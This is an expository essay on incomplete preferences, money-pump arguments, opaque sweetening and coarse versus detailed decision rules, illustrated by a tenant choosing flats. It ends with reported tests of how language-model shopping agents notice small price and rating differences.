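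Such caution defeats the two-step pump, but Gustafsson constructed a longer one that works on cautious agents. Suppose again that the tenant prefers one flat to another only if it scores higher at every weight on price from 0.4 to 0.6. The tenant holds A+, which scores 8.2 for price and 4 for location, and knows that the agency will make up to four offers, stopping if the tenant accepts one.

| Offer | Flat in exchange for A+ | Price | Location |
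|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | A at a still higher rent | 7.8 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | B at a higher rent | 3.8 | 8 |

At the fourth offer, the tenant has no preference between A+ and the more expensive B, and might take either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the more expensive B and can't lead to anything the tenant prefers to B, so a cautious tenant would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A at its highest rent and B, and the tenant might take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with A at its highest rent and can't lead to anything the tenant prefers to A. So the cautious tenant accepts the first offer, and pays more for the same rooms than if they had refused all four offers and kept A+.

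The argument is weakest where it relies on the tenant's caution. A tenant who plans to refuse all four offers will never prefer to abandon the plan, since the tenant doesn't consider any of the four flats better than A+. The tenant pays only for fear of departing from the plan for no reason. The candidate in the dean's office, by contrast, could refuse everything only by turning down the assistant professorship despite preferring it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

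Even if Gustafsson's argument succeeds, it requires only that a rational agent be able to rank any two flats when needed. He compares the agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum without storing them all. A tenant who has never compared two flats therefore has a gap in their preferences only if comparing them would fail to produce a ranking. The argument also doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet such an agency. Gustafsson holds that if preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in all of them. The argument is therefore a poor guide to how much a real tenant stands to lose.

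### Remembering what you turned down

The tenant could avoid the two-step pump by adopting a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, the tenant would refuse A because it is worse than A+. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley uses this kind of policy to dispute the claim that advanced artificial agents must have complete preferences. He points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, so they are not theorems. He also doubts that such agents would lack a policy of this kind.

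This simple version of the policy can leave the tenant with nowhere to live. Suppose the tenant swaps A+ for B, the deal for B falls through, and A is the only flat left. The tenant would then refuse A because it was worse than A+. Petersen offers a more careful version in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given its present preferences. If there are several, it rules out any that were worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. Because the agent uses the past only to choose among acceptable plans, it never acts against its present preferences.

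Petersen was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences choose strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards. Their post *Why Not Subagents?* also shows why no ordinary utility function fits such agents. Suppose someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A utility function would have to give all three the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom. Petersen proves that an agent with the tie-breaking rule avoids both money pumps that force a loss and those that only permit one. The proof covers agents that plan by backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

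The result requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, even if the other steps in the cycle are indifferent. It does not require completeness or even transitivity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality demands no more than this. The tenant meets the condition, but the candidate in the dean's office does not.

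Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He agrees that this policy would block his four-offer pump if rationality required agents to follow it, but he doesn't see why rationality would require that. When the tenant is choosing between B and A, A+ is no longer available, and Gustafsson regards the lost chance to have it as a sunk cost. A tenant who has no preference between the remaining flats seems to do nothing wrong by taking either.

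The comparison with sunk costs is not entirely fair. Sunk costs usually mislead people by making them choose something they like less, such as the rest of a boring film, and a tie-breaker can't do that. The tenant loses nothing by remembering A+. But Gustafsson can accept that the policy is harmless and still ask what is wrong with a tenant who doesn't follow it and ends up with A. If nothing is wrong, a rational agent can knowingly end up with A when it could have kept A+. Petersen's theorems show that incomplete preferences can be safe when combined with the right rule, which is all an agent's designer needs, but they don't show that rationality requires the rule.

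The policy also makes behavior depend on history. A tenant who gave up A+ for B will refuse A, but a tenant with the same preferences who started with B might accept it. The first tenant now acts as if B were better than A. This could happen more and more until the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete, a worry Petersen calls the trammelling concern. It matters most to people who want to build agents with preferential gaps.

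Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The objection is partly right, because an agent that foresees all its choices settles them when it picks a plan, but the agent still had no preference about which plan to pick. Petersen also proves that when unforeseen options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the agent can come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

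### Can anyone exploit an agent with clumpy values?

Martin Peterson used money-pump arguments against Hsieh's clumps, which are broad groups such as "decent home", and also against parity and rough equality.

In the flats example, the money pump against clumps would again have the agent trade A+ for B and then B for A. The agent might accept both trades, because all three flats are decent homes. It loses something by doing so only if it prefers A+ to A. If it cares only about having a decent home, A is just as good as A+, and the higher rent is no loss by its own standards. If it also prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats, it does lose out. But the clumps are not the cause, because any agent that prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B is open to the same trades.

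*Clumps and Pumps*, the 2012 *Utilitas* article that rejects Peterson's argument, explains why the trades in this dispute come as a surprise to the agent. If the agent knew the series would leave it worse off, one could object that it should never have started. But by Gustafsson's standard, a money pump that relies on surprise can't show that an agent is irrational, because the exploiter knows more than the agent. The pump against clumps would therefore be weak evidence of irrationality even if the trades left the agent worse off.

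### A discount in a sealed envelope

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble in a single gamble, even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. It concerns a lack of preference that Hare describes as insensitive to mild sweetening, which is how the tenant feels about the flats.

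Suppose a letting agent has two numbered envelopes and tosses a coin to decide which one gets the lease for flat A, putting the lease for flat B in the other. The agent then slightly lowers the rent on the lease in the second envelope. The tenant must choose an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (8 for price, 4 for location) | B (4, 8) |
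| Discounted | B at a lower rent (4.2, 8) | A+ (8.2, 4) |

The discounted envelope looks like the obvious choice. Both envelopes offer an even chance of each flat, but the discounted one offers each at a lower rent. It averages 6.2 for price and 6 for location, while the plain envelope averages 6 for both. If *w* is the weight on price, the plain envelope is worth 6 on average and the discounted one is worth 6 + 0.2*w*, so the discounted one is worth more whenever *w* is above zero.

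Yet if the coin landed heads, the discounted envelope contains B at a lower rent, and the tenant doesn't prefer that to A. If it landed tails, the discounted envelope contains A+, and the tenant doesn't prefer that to B. The tenant can be certain that they would not prefer the contents of the discounted envelope after opening both, which raises the question of why they should prefer that envelope now.

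Several philosophers have concluded that the tenant may take either envelope. One argument is that people should be able to defer to what they would want if they knew all the facts. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this principle fails in other cases. Suppose one envelope contains A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and the other contains the reverse. A fully informed tenant would prefer one envelope to the other, but a tenant who doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent. Similarly, someone offered bets on a coin knows that a fully informed person would bet on the winning side, but it may still be rational not to bet.

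Another argument for allowing either envelope is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, and the discounted envelope can't lead to an outcome the tenant would prefer to the alternative. Francis and Gustafsson respond by looking at the reasons behind the tenant's preferences. Location favors the discounted envelope by 4 points on heads and the plain one by 4 points on tails, so the location differences cancel out. Price favors the plain envelope by 3.8 points on heads and the discounted one by 4.2 points on tails. The tenant cares about nothing else, so the reasons favor the discounted envelope overall, even though they don't determine which flat is better.

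Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. Their main argument in this case starts by swapping the plain envelope's contents, so that it holds B on heads and A on tails. The discounted envelope is better than this swapped envelope however the coin lands, because it contains the same flat at a lower rent. If the tenant is indifferent between the plain and swapped envelopes, then by transitivity the discounted envelope is better than the plain one.

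A critic could object that because the tenant can't rank A against B, the tenant need not be indifferent to the swap. Francis and Gustafsson answer this by adding a third option that is clearly worse than both. For the flats, it could be a damp, expensive, badly located basement. The table shows four envelopes whose contents depend on the roll of a die.

| Envelope | Roll of 1–2 | Roll of 3–4 | Roll of 5–6 |
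|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Basement |
| 2 | Basement | B | A |
| 3 | B | Basement | A |
| 4 | B | A | Basement |

Each envelope after the first is the previous one with the basement and a better flat swapped. The three results of the die are equally likely, so the tenant should be indifferent to each swap and, by transitivity, between the first envelope and the fourth. Both give the basement on a roll of 5 or 6, so the tenant can ignore that column. The remaining columns give an even chance of A or B in both envelopes, with the two flats swapped in the fourth.

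This is a strong argument, because none of its steps requires the tenant to rank A against B. Someone who still thinks choosing the plain envelope is permissible has to reject transitivity, the practice of ignoring results on which two gambles agree, or the idea that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely results leads to the better flat. Each of these is harder to give up than the thought about opening the envelopes. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues more broadly that no decision theory that allows for such ambivalence can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints.

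Hare's own rule, prospectism, permits an option if it comes out best on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. It forbids the plain envelope, which loses at every weight. But it allows the tenant to swap A+ for B, which is better at a weight of 0.4, and then B for A, which is better at a weight of 0.6. Peterson (2015) raised this kind of objection in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement meant to avoid it. An agent could also block this sequence of swaps by adding Petersen's tie-breaker to Hare's rule, which would not change the verdict on the envelopes.

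### When neither prize is better than what you have

A variation on the envelopes is harder to settle. Suppose the tenant lives in flat C, which scores 5.9 for both price and location. An envelope contains A or B with equal probability, at the original rents. On average, its contents score 6 for price and 6 for location, so the envelope is worth slightly more than C at every weight. But the tenant prefers neither A nor B to C, since A is worth only 5.6 at a weight of 0.4 and B is worth only 5.6 at a weight of 0.6.

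Lederman (2023) argues in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the tenant should not prefer the envelope. His principle of Negative Dominance states that an agent may prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferable to some possible outcome of the second. The tenant will end up in either A or B, not in an average of the two. In Lederman's own example, a shopper has an equal chance of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The shopper would like to gain one of each, the average result, but doesn't prefer either possible result to having no trade.

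Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer the discounted envelope in Hare's puzzle. The principle requires only that at least one possible content of the preferred envelope be preferable to one of the other's, and A+ in the discounted envelope is preferable to A in the plain one. Lederman shows that an agent can satisfy both Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance.

Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. Lederman proves that, given some other plausible assumptions, agents whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy both principles. He keeps Negative Dominance and constructs a consistent theory with a weaker form of Independence. This has a serious drawback,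 because the usual way to model incomplete preferences, with a set of utility functions, implies Independence and so has to be given up. The range of weights used for the flats is a model of this kind.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a job that offers a choice between a sure package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation at a steady rate would presumably take the sure package, because it exceeds the gamble's average in both respects. Yet the same person might not prefer it to either of the packages in the gamble.

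Whether the tenant should take the envelope may depend on why they can't rank the flats. If they have an exact weight but don't know it, they should take the envelope, because it is better on average whatever the weight is. This doesn't violate Lederman's principle, Negative Dominance, because at any exact weight at least one of A and B is better than C. If there is no exact weight, the tenant can't assume that one of the flats in the envelope is better than C, and the principle is much more tempting. But the tenant in Hare's puzzle can't assume they will get a better flat either, and they should still take the discounted envelope.

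Gustafsson defends Independence with another money pump. But his argument for the strong form of the axiom assumes completeness, so it isn't decisive against someone who starts with incomplete preferences.

### Steps too small to notice

An agent that ignores small gains usually ignores small losses too, and these can add up. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.5 holds a flat worth 6 points overall. A landlord offers to swap it for one worth 5.6, then one worth 5.2, then one worth 4.8. The agent has no preference in any of these choices and might accept every time, losing 1.2 points in total.

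Remembering the flats it has turned down would protect this agent. Once it holds the flat worth 5.6, it can compare the next offer, worth 5.2, with the flat it started with. The offer is 0.8 below that original flat, so the agent refuses. With this policy, its total loss can never exceed the threshold.

Quinn's self-torturer, introduced earlier with Andreou's categories, is harder to protect from a money pump. In the original 1990 puzzle, his device has a thousand settings above zero, and he receives $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He can never turn it back down. He feels no difference between neighboring settings, so with the payment he prefers the next one rather than lacking a preference. At the top, he would return all $10 million to be free of the pain, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 options. The pump with the payment first works on cycles of any length, including this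 one.

Petersen's tie-breaker can't help him because there are no ties to break. The simpler policy of never taking anything worse than an option he has already turned down would stop him before he reached a setting worse than zero. But to follow it, he would have to refuse a setting he prefers to his current one.

One proposed solution is to deny that the self-torturer should prefer every next setting. Gustafsson's coffee example supports this. Someone may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but able to tell one from three. They can then distinguish the first two cups indirectly, because only one of them tastes different from the third. Similarly, the self-torturer could compare neighboring settings with a much lower one and discover that a step he can't feel directly still brings him closer to agony. The step may still be worth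 taking for $10,000, but his inability to feel the difference isn't enough to show that it is.

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This would work if the self-torturer could do it, but when he reaches that point he will still prefer to go one step further. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to follow a plan against one's preference at the time. A defender of Quinn can reply that the self-torturer has good reason not to trust his preference for one more step, because it is the same preference that leads to the top setting.

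Andreou's rule against choosing settings in a worse category has a similar problem, because it doesn't determine exactly where to stop. The self-torturer still has to stop at some setting, even though moving up once more would earn him another $10,000 and feel no different.

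## When does a coarse rule choose as well as a detailed one?

Most users care more about whether an AI agent finds them a good flat than whether it is rational. Ignoring small differences between options often makes its choices only slightly worse, and in some tests coarse rules chose better than detailed ones.

### Differences smaller than the error

Suppose two options differ in true value by 1 point, and an agent measures each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 5√2, or about 7.1, so the better option gets the higher score only about 55.6% of the time. Choosing the higher-scoring option gains the agent about 0.056 points on average over tossing a coin. If measuring the options takes more than 0.056 points' worth of effort, the agent should toss the coin. Averaging about 82 measurements of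 each option would make it right 90% of the time, but would gain only 0.4 points per choice over the coin toss.

Measurement helps much more when the gap is large. With a true gap of 10 points and the same measurement error, the higher score is right 92% of the time, and following it gains 4.2 points. That is about 75 times the gain for a 1-point gap, although the gap is only ten times as large.

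Suppose the agent choosing between the flats knows every rent exactly but estimates each location score with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The true averages are 6.1 for A+ and 6 for B, and the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The agent therefore again picks A+ about 55.6% of the time, which gains it less than 0.006 points on average over choosing at random. A+ and A, however, are the same flat at different rents, so any error in the location score affects both equally. An agent that ignores every gap below 0.5 because its scores are noisy loses almost nothing when choosing between A+ and B, but it gives up a guaranteed gain when choosing between A+ and A.

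Noise is a reason to skip a measurement, but not to discard one the agent has already made. Rounding 6.1 to 6 at that point saves no effort, and a guide that is right 55.6% of the time is still better than chance.

### Simple rules against regression

An agent's weights can be as noisy as its scores. It usually has to learn from past cases how much each attribute matters. The standard tool is multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit those cases. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as regression did. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, add that even random weights worked if each had the right sign. They also cite Einhorn and Hogarth's 1975 finding that in such cases the attributes typically explain no more than about half of the variation in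 the outcome and are correlated with one another.

A coarse rule chooses better when attributes rise and fall together, because each can then stand in for the others. Suppose price matters twice as much as location, and both scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If the scores are uncorrelated, an equal-weight total ranks 90% of pairs of flats in the same order as the correct total. This rises to 94% with a correlation of 0.5 and falls to 75% with a correlation of −0.8. Housing markets are probably closer to the last case, because cheap flats tend to be badly located, as A is. Dawes's result therefore supports equal weights less strongly for an agent that shops than for one that predicts grades.

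*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, is the best-known comparison of simple rules with regression. It used 20 datasets on subjects ranging from house prices to how long mammals sleep. The task was to predict which of two items ranked higher on some outcome, such as which of two houses sold for more. One rule, take-the-best, decides by the most reliable attribute that separates the two items. Another, tallying, counts the attributes that favor each item. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out that tallying ignores how far one item leads on an attribute, so a single large difference can't dominate the result as it can in an equal-weight total.

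| Rule | Attributes used per choice, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One deciding attribute, searched for in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old cases best, but its accuracy fell nine points on new ones, compared with four points each for take-the-best and tallying. On the new cases, take-the-best was three points more accurate than regression, although it used less than a third of the attributes.

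These figures reveal little about small differences, because none of the rules had access to them. The researchers had split each attribute at its median, so a house counted only as having many or few bedrooms, or high or low taxes. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek later fitted linear rules to 51 datasets, including these 20, using both the original numbers and median splits. The linear rules were right 79% of the time on average with the numbers and 74% with the splits. That five-point drop is larger than the margin by which take-the-best had beaten regression.

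### Bias and variance

Goldstein and Gigerenzer use the weather to explain how a better fit can produce worse predictions. They fitted curves to New York's daily temperatures in 2004, using polynomials, which can bend more often as their degree rises. A polynomial of degree 25 missed the 2004 temperatures by 4.3°F on average, and one of degree 4 missed by 5.1°F. But when they used the curves to forecast 2005, degree 4 did best, and the errors gradually grew at higher degrees because the extra bends followed weather peculiar to 2004.

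Statisticians divide prediction error into bias and variance. Bias comes from a rule's fixed assumptions, and more data can't remove it. Variance comes from a rule's sensitivity to the particular cases it learned from, and it shrinks with more cases. Take-the-best has a strong bias because it assumes one attribute is enough, but it only has to learn which attributes are most reliable. Regression makes a weaker assumption but has to estimate a weight for every attribute, and a small sample can make those estimates very inaccurate.

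Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a business rule that counts customers as inactive nine months after their last purchase. This ranking is very coarse, since a customer who bought something eight months ago counts the same as one who bought something yesterday. The rule probably has a high bias, but the firm has only one number to estimate. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, a 2008 study by Wübben and Wangenheim found that a rule of this kind performed as well as a standard statistical model.

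The same reasoning applies to an agent that uses a dozen past choices to infer how much a user cares about rent. If its estimated weight varies between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on which dozen choices it saw, assuming a weight of 0.5 may serve the user better.

Which simple rule does best depends on the attributes. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, take-the-best does relatively well when some attributes are much more reliable than others, when attributes overlap in what they indicate, and when information is scarce. Tallying does relatively well when the attributes are about equally reliable and overlap little, since it gains most over take-the-best when each further attribute adds new information. Einhorn and Hogarth found that correlated attributes favor equal weights, but they were comparing equal weights with regression, which has trouble separating the effects of correlated attributes.

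### When the most important attribute is enough

Variance explains why a detailed rule can do badly, but not why a lexicographic rule should do well. A lexicographic rule decides by the most important attribute that separates two options. It does well partly because it often makes the same choice as a linear rule with the correct weights. Şimşek reviews three conditions that guarantee that the two rules agree.

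The simplest is dominance, since both rules always choose an option that dominates the other.

Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition and requires knowing only the order of the weights. Şimşek's example compares two piles of American coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it doesn't dominate. But its running total of coins, counted from the most valuable type down, is always higher: 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. Someone who knows only the order of the coins' values can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more.

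Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, prove this by rearranging the sum. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are one option's leads on three attributes, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, then its overall lead is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

The weights never increase from one attribute to the next, so each weight or difference of weights on the right is zero or more. If the running totals d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are also zero or more, the overall lead can't be negative.

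The flats meet the condition if price matters at least as much as location. A+ leads B by 4.2 points on price and by 0.2 in total, so it is better at every price weight of 0.5 or more. An agent that knows only the order of the two attributes can safely choose it. If its rent were slightly higher, giving a price score of 7.8, its total would be 0.2 below B's, and knowing the order would no longer guarantee that it was the better choice.

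The third condition is that weights fall steeply, each exceeding the sum of all later ones, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If every attribute is a yes-or-no feature, later attributes can then never overturn an earlier one. They can with finer scores. For example, if price has a weight of 1 and location 0.5, a three-point lead on location outweighs a one-point lead on price.

Cumulative dominance is common when attributes are yes-or-no features. In the simplest model that Baucells and colleagues study, each option has each feature with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is one half and there are three features, one of two options dominates the other or is identical to it 72% of the time. With ten features, this falls to 11%. Cumulative dominance holds 97% of the time with three features and 67% with ten. A second model adds positive correlation between features,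 which makes cumulative dominance even more common. Baucells and colleagues leave negative correlation to future work, though it is likely between low rent and good location.

Long lists of options can help too. According to *Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?*, simple lexicographic rules approach perfection as the number of options grows, partly because a long enough list almost certainly contains an option with every desirable feature. But this perfection is judged only by the coarse features. If the feature is "low rent", A and A+ both have it, so taking A would not count as a mistake.

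In Şimşek's 51 datasets, only 17% of the linear rules fitted to median-split data had steep weights. Cumulative dominance, counting exact ties, held for 87% of pairs in the median-split data and 58% in the original numbers. Lexicographic and linear rules agreed on 93% of pairs in the median-split data and 83% in the original numbers, where the lexicographic rule was on average 98% and 94% as accurate as the linear rule. Şimşek gave the lexicographic rule the linear rule's order of attributes, so these figures show how well it can imitate a linear rule, not how well it would do if it had to learn the order itself. But on one numeric dataset, its accuracy was only 51% of the linear rule's, no better than a coin toss.

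Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it counts every wrong choice equally, whether it costs the user a cent or half the value of a flat. Baucells and colleagues therefore calculate how much a rule can lose. For example, one option might have only the most important of three yes-or-no features, and another only the remaining two. A lexicographic agent takes the first option and can lose at most a third of the maximum value, which happens if all the weights are equal. An agent that counts features takes the second, and can lose nearly all of the maximum value if the top feature has almost all the weight.

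The guarantee is much weaker with fine-grained scores, because a tiny advantage on the top attribute can then decide the choice, as when the phone buyer gave up half the storage to save one cent.

### Using the information, but trusting it less

Take-the-best can lose its advantage over regression as data accumulate. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalyzed the house-price dataset, which has ten attributes and 231 pairs of houses. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both had learned from 20 pairs, but regression did better after 100.

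More importantly, a designer doesn't have to choose between ordinary regression and a simple rule. Ridge regression, a common method in machine learning, finds the weights that minimize

squared prediction error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ pulls all the weights towards zero, so that a few odd cases can't produce extreme weights. In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of the prior, which is the belief, before seeing the data, that the weights are small.

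Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each attribute's effect is known, for example that a larger house never sells for less because of its size. They prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach 1. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any choice, so the limiting model chooses as if all attributes had equal weight. This rule is called tallying, and its weights stay equal however much data there is.

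A different prior produces take-the-best. Regression accounts for overlap between attributes, such as the number of bedrooms and the living space, whereas take-the-best evaluates each attribute separately. Parpart and colleagues built a model that uses a prior to suppress information about overlap and chooses according to the attribute with the strongest signal. Its choices match those of ordinary regression when the prior is weak and those of take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong.

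In both models, priors of intermediate strength predicted best on each of the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, with results averaged over 1,000 random divisions into learning and test cases. For the first model, this was true with 10, 20 or 115 learning pairs, although two datasets were too small for the 115-pair test. Regression also beat tallying when both were given the direction of each attribute's effect. Some of tallying's earlier success may therefore have come from regression getting a direction wrong in a small sample.

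Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that it is better to give it less weight. This seems right in principle, but it requires a suitable prior. In their results, a prior of intermediate strength did best on the test cases, but a real agent has to choose the strength before it sees those cases. With ten past cases it might choose badly, whereas tallying doesn't require this choice. Their tests also used median-split attributes, so they concern how to weight attributes, not whether to notice a slightly lower rent. The principle still applies to the rent, because an agent that doubts a small difference can give it less weight instead of ignoring it.

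*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a method that pulls regression weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best instead of towards zero, so the simple rule is a starting point that data can correct.

*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that scoring rules with only five attributes and whole-number weights from −3 to 3 did about as well across 22 datasets as logistic regression, with or without regularization, which penalizes extreme weights. The regression models used 38 attributes on average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better than the simple rules. Given one case with the outcome being predicted and one without, they ranked the pair correctly 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the simple rules.

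*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its information is. It derives take-the-best as the best policy when some attributes are more reliable than others, and tallying when all are equally reliable. Take-the-best and the derived policy made the same choice in all 26,696 simulated comparisons that met the proof's conditions. This supports the mathematics but doesn't show that real problems meet those conditions.

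*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares ways of predicting which of two options a language model will choose in decisions about drugs, policies and software. Counting the attributes in favor of each option predicted 63% of choices, adding up the differences predicted 69%, and a model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80%. Knowing the sizes of the differences apparently helped prediction, although counting also produces more ties, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. The test did not measure how good the choices were.

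### Which small improvements can an agent ignore?

An agent can ignore a small difference between two options if finding it would take more effort than the difference is worth. This is true of many comparisons like A+ against B, where the agent would have to inspect both locations carefully to gain a few thousandths of a point. An inspection that isn't worthwhile for one tenant may become so if the agent can reuse the measurements to improve the choices of ten thousand.

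The agent can also ignore improvements that could not change the choice. Suppose price has a weight of 0.8 and location 0.2, both scored from 0 to 10. Location can add at most 2 points to the difference between two flats' total scores, so a flat that leads by more than 2.5 points on price wins whatever their locations. The agent can stop without looking up the locations. If the lead is smaller, it should continue, because choosing the worse flat might harm the user far more than a longer search would.

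An agent should not ignore a known improvement to an otherwise identical option. Choosing A+ over A for its lower rent requires no weights and no estimate of location, so the arguments from noise and variance don't apply. An agent that ranks flats by broad grades can still use dominance to break ties.

Small differences also deserve more attention when ignoring them biases a coarse rule in the same direction every time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but the losses from scoring only location add up. High average accuracy can hide these losses, especially when a simple score groups together people with different needs.

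## Do language models notice small improvements when they choose and judge?

In 2025, researchers offered language models the same product at two prices, and some of the models often bought the more expensive one. A shopper can choose the cheaper one without deciding how much each attribute matters or estimating quality.

### Eight listings, one slightly better

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store called ACES, which displays eight products in two rows of four. In one set of tests, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a customer rating 0.1 higher. The model received a screenshot of the page and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. Choosing any of the other seven listings counted as a failure, so a model that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

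| Model (tested in 2025) | Failures, 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
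| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually failed less often, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating about four times as often as Sonnet 3.7. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they are slow for shopping. There seems to be no published rerun of this test with models released in 2026, so current agents may fail less often than the models tested.

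The better listing dominates the other seven, so incomparability can't explain why a model fails to choose it. The model must have overlooked the difference, dismissed it, slipped, or favored another listing for its position on the page. GPT-4.1 failed 9.3% of the time with a 1% discount but 1.2% with a 10% discount, so slips alone can't explain the results if they are equally likely whatever the discount, as they are in Shubatt and Yang's model of noisy comparison.

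The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations for failed trials varied. Some described all eight products as identical. Others identified the best listing but gave no reason for choosing another. Others said that the difference was insignificant, that the model preferred the "standard" price, or that the lower price was probably a display error. Only the explanation that the difference was insignificant resembles a threshold rule. In the display-error explanation, the model detected the lower price but counted it against the listing.

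Another test suggests that this suspicion mattered. Allouah and colleagues gave the eight identical products random prices with a standard deviation of 30 cents, which puts the cheapest about 17 cents below the next on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest only 8.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% when one product had a 10% discount. For any product costing more than $1.70, 17 cents is less than 10% of the price, so the model could evidently detect small price differences. The discounted product may have looked odd beside seven matching prices, and random prices left no standard price to prefer. Varied prices may also have drawn more attention to price.

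Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3% of the time with the random prices and GPT-4.1 failed 12.6% of the time, both worse than with a single 1% discount. They may have had more trouble finding the lowest of eight similar numbers than spotting one that differed from the rest.

### What a small improvement is worth among different products

Allouah and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on pages of eight different products, such as eight office lamps. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. They then fitted a model in which every product has a utility U, and the chance of choosing product j is

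e^U(j) / (sum of e^U(k) over all eight products)

A change in price or rating alters U, and the size of the effect shows how heavily the agent weights that attribute. For some of these changes, the table gives the price increase that would cancel out the benefit.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 113% | 91% | 17% |
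| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |

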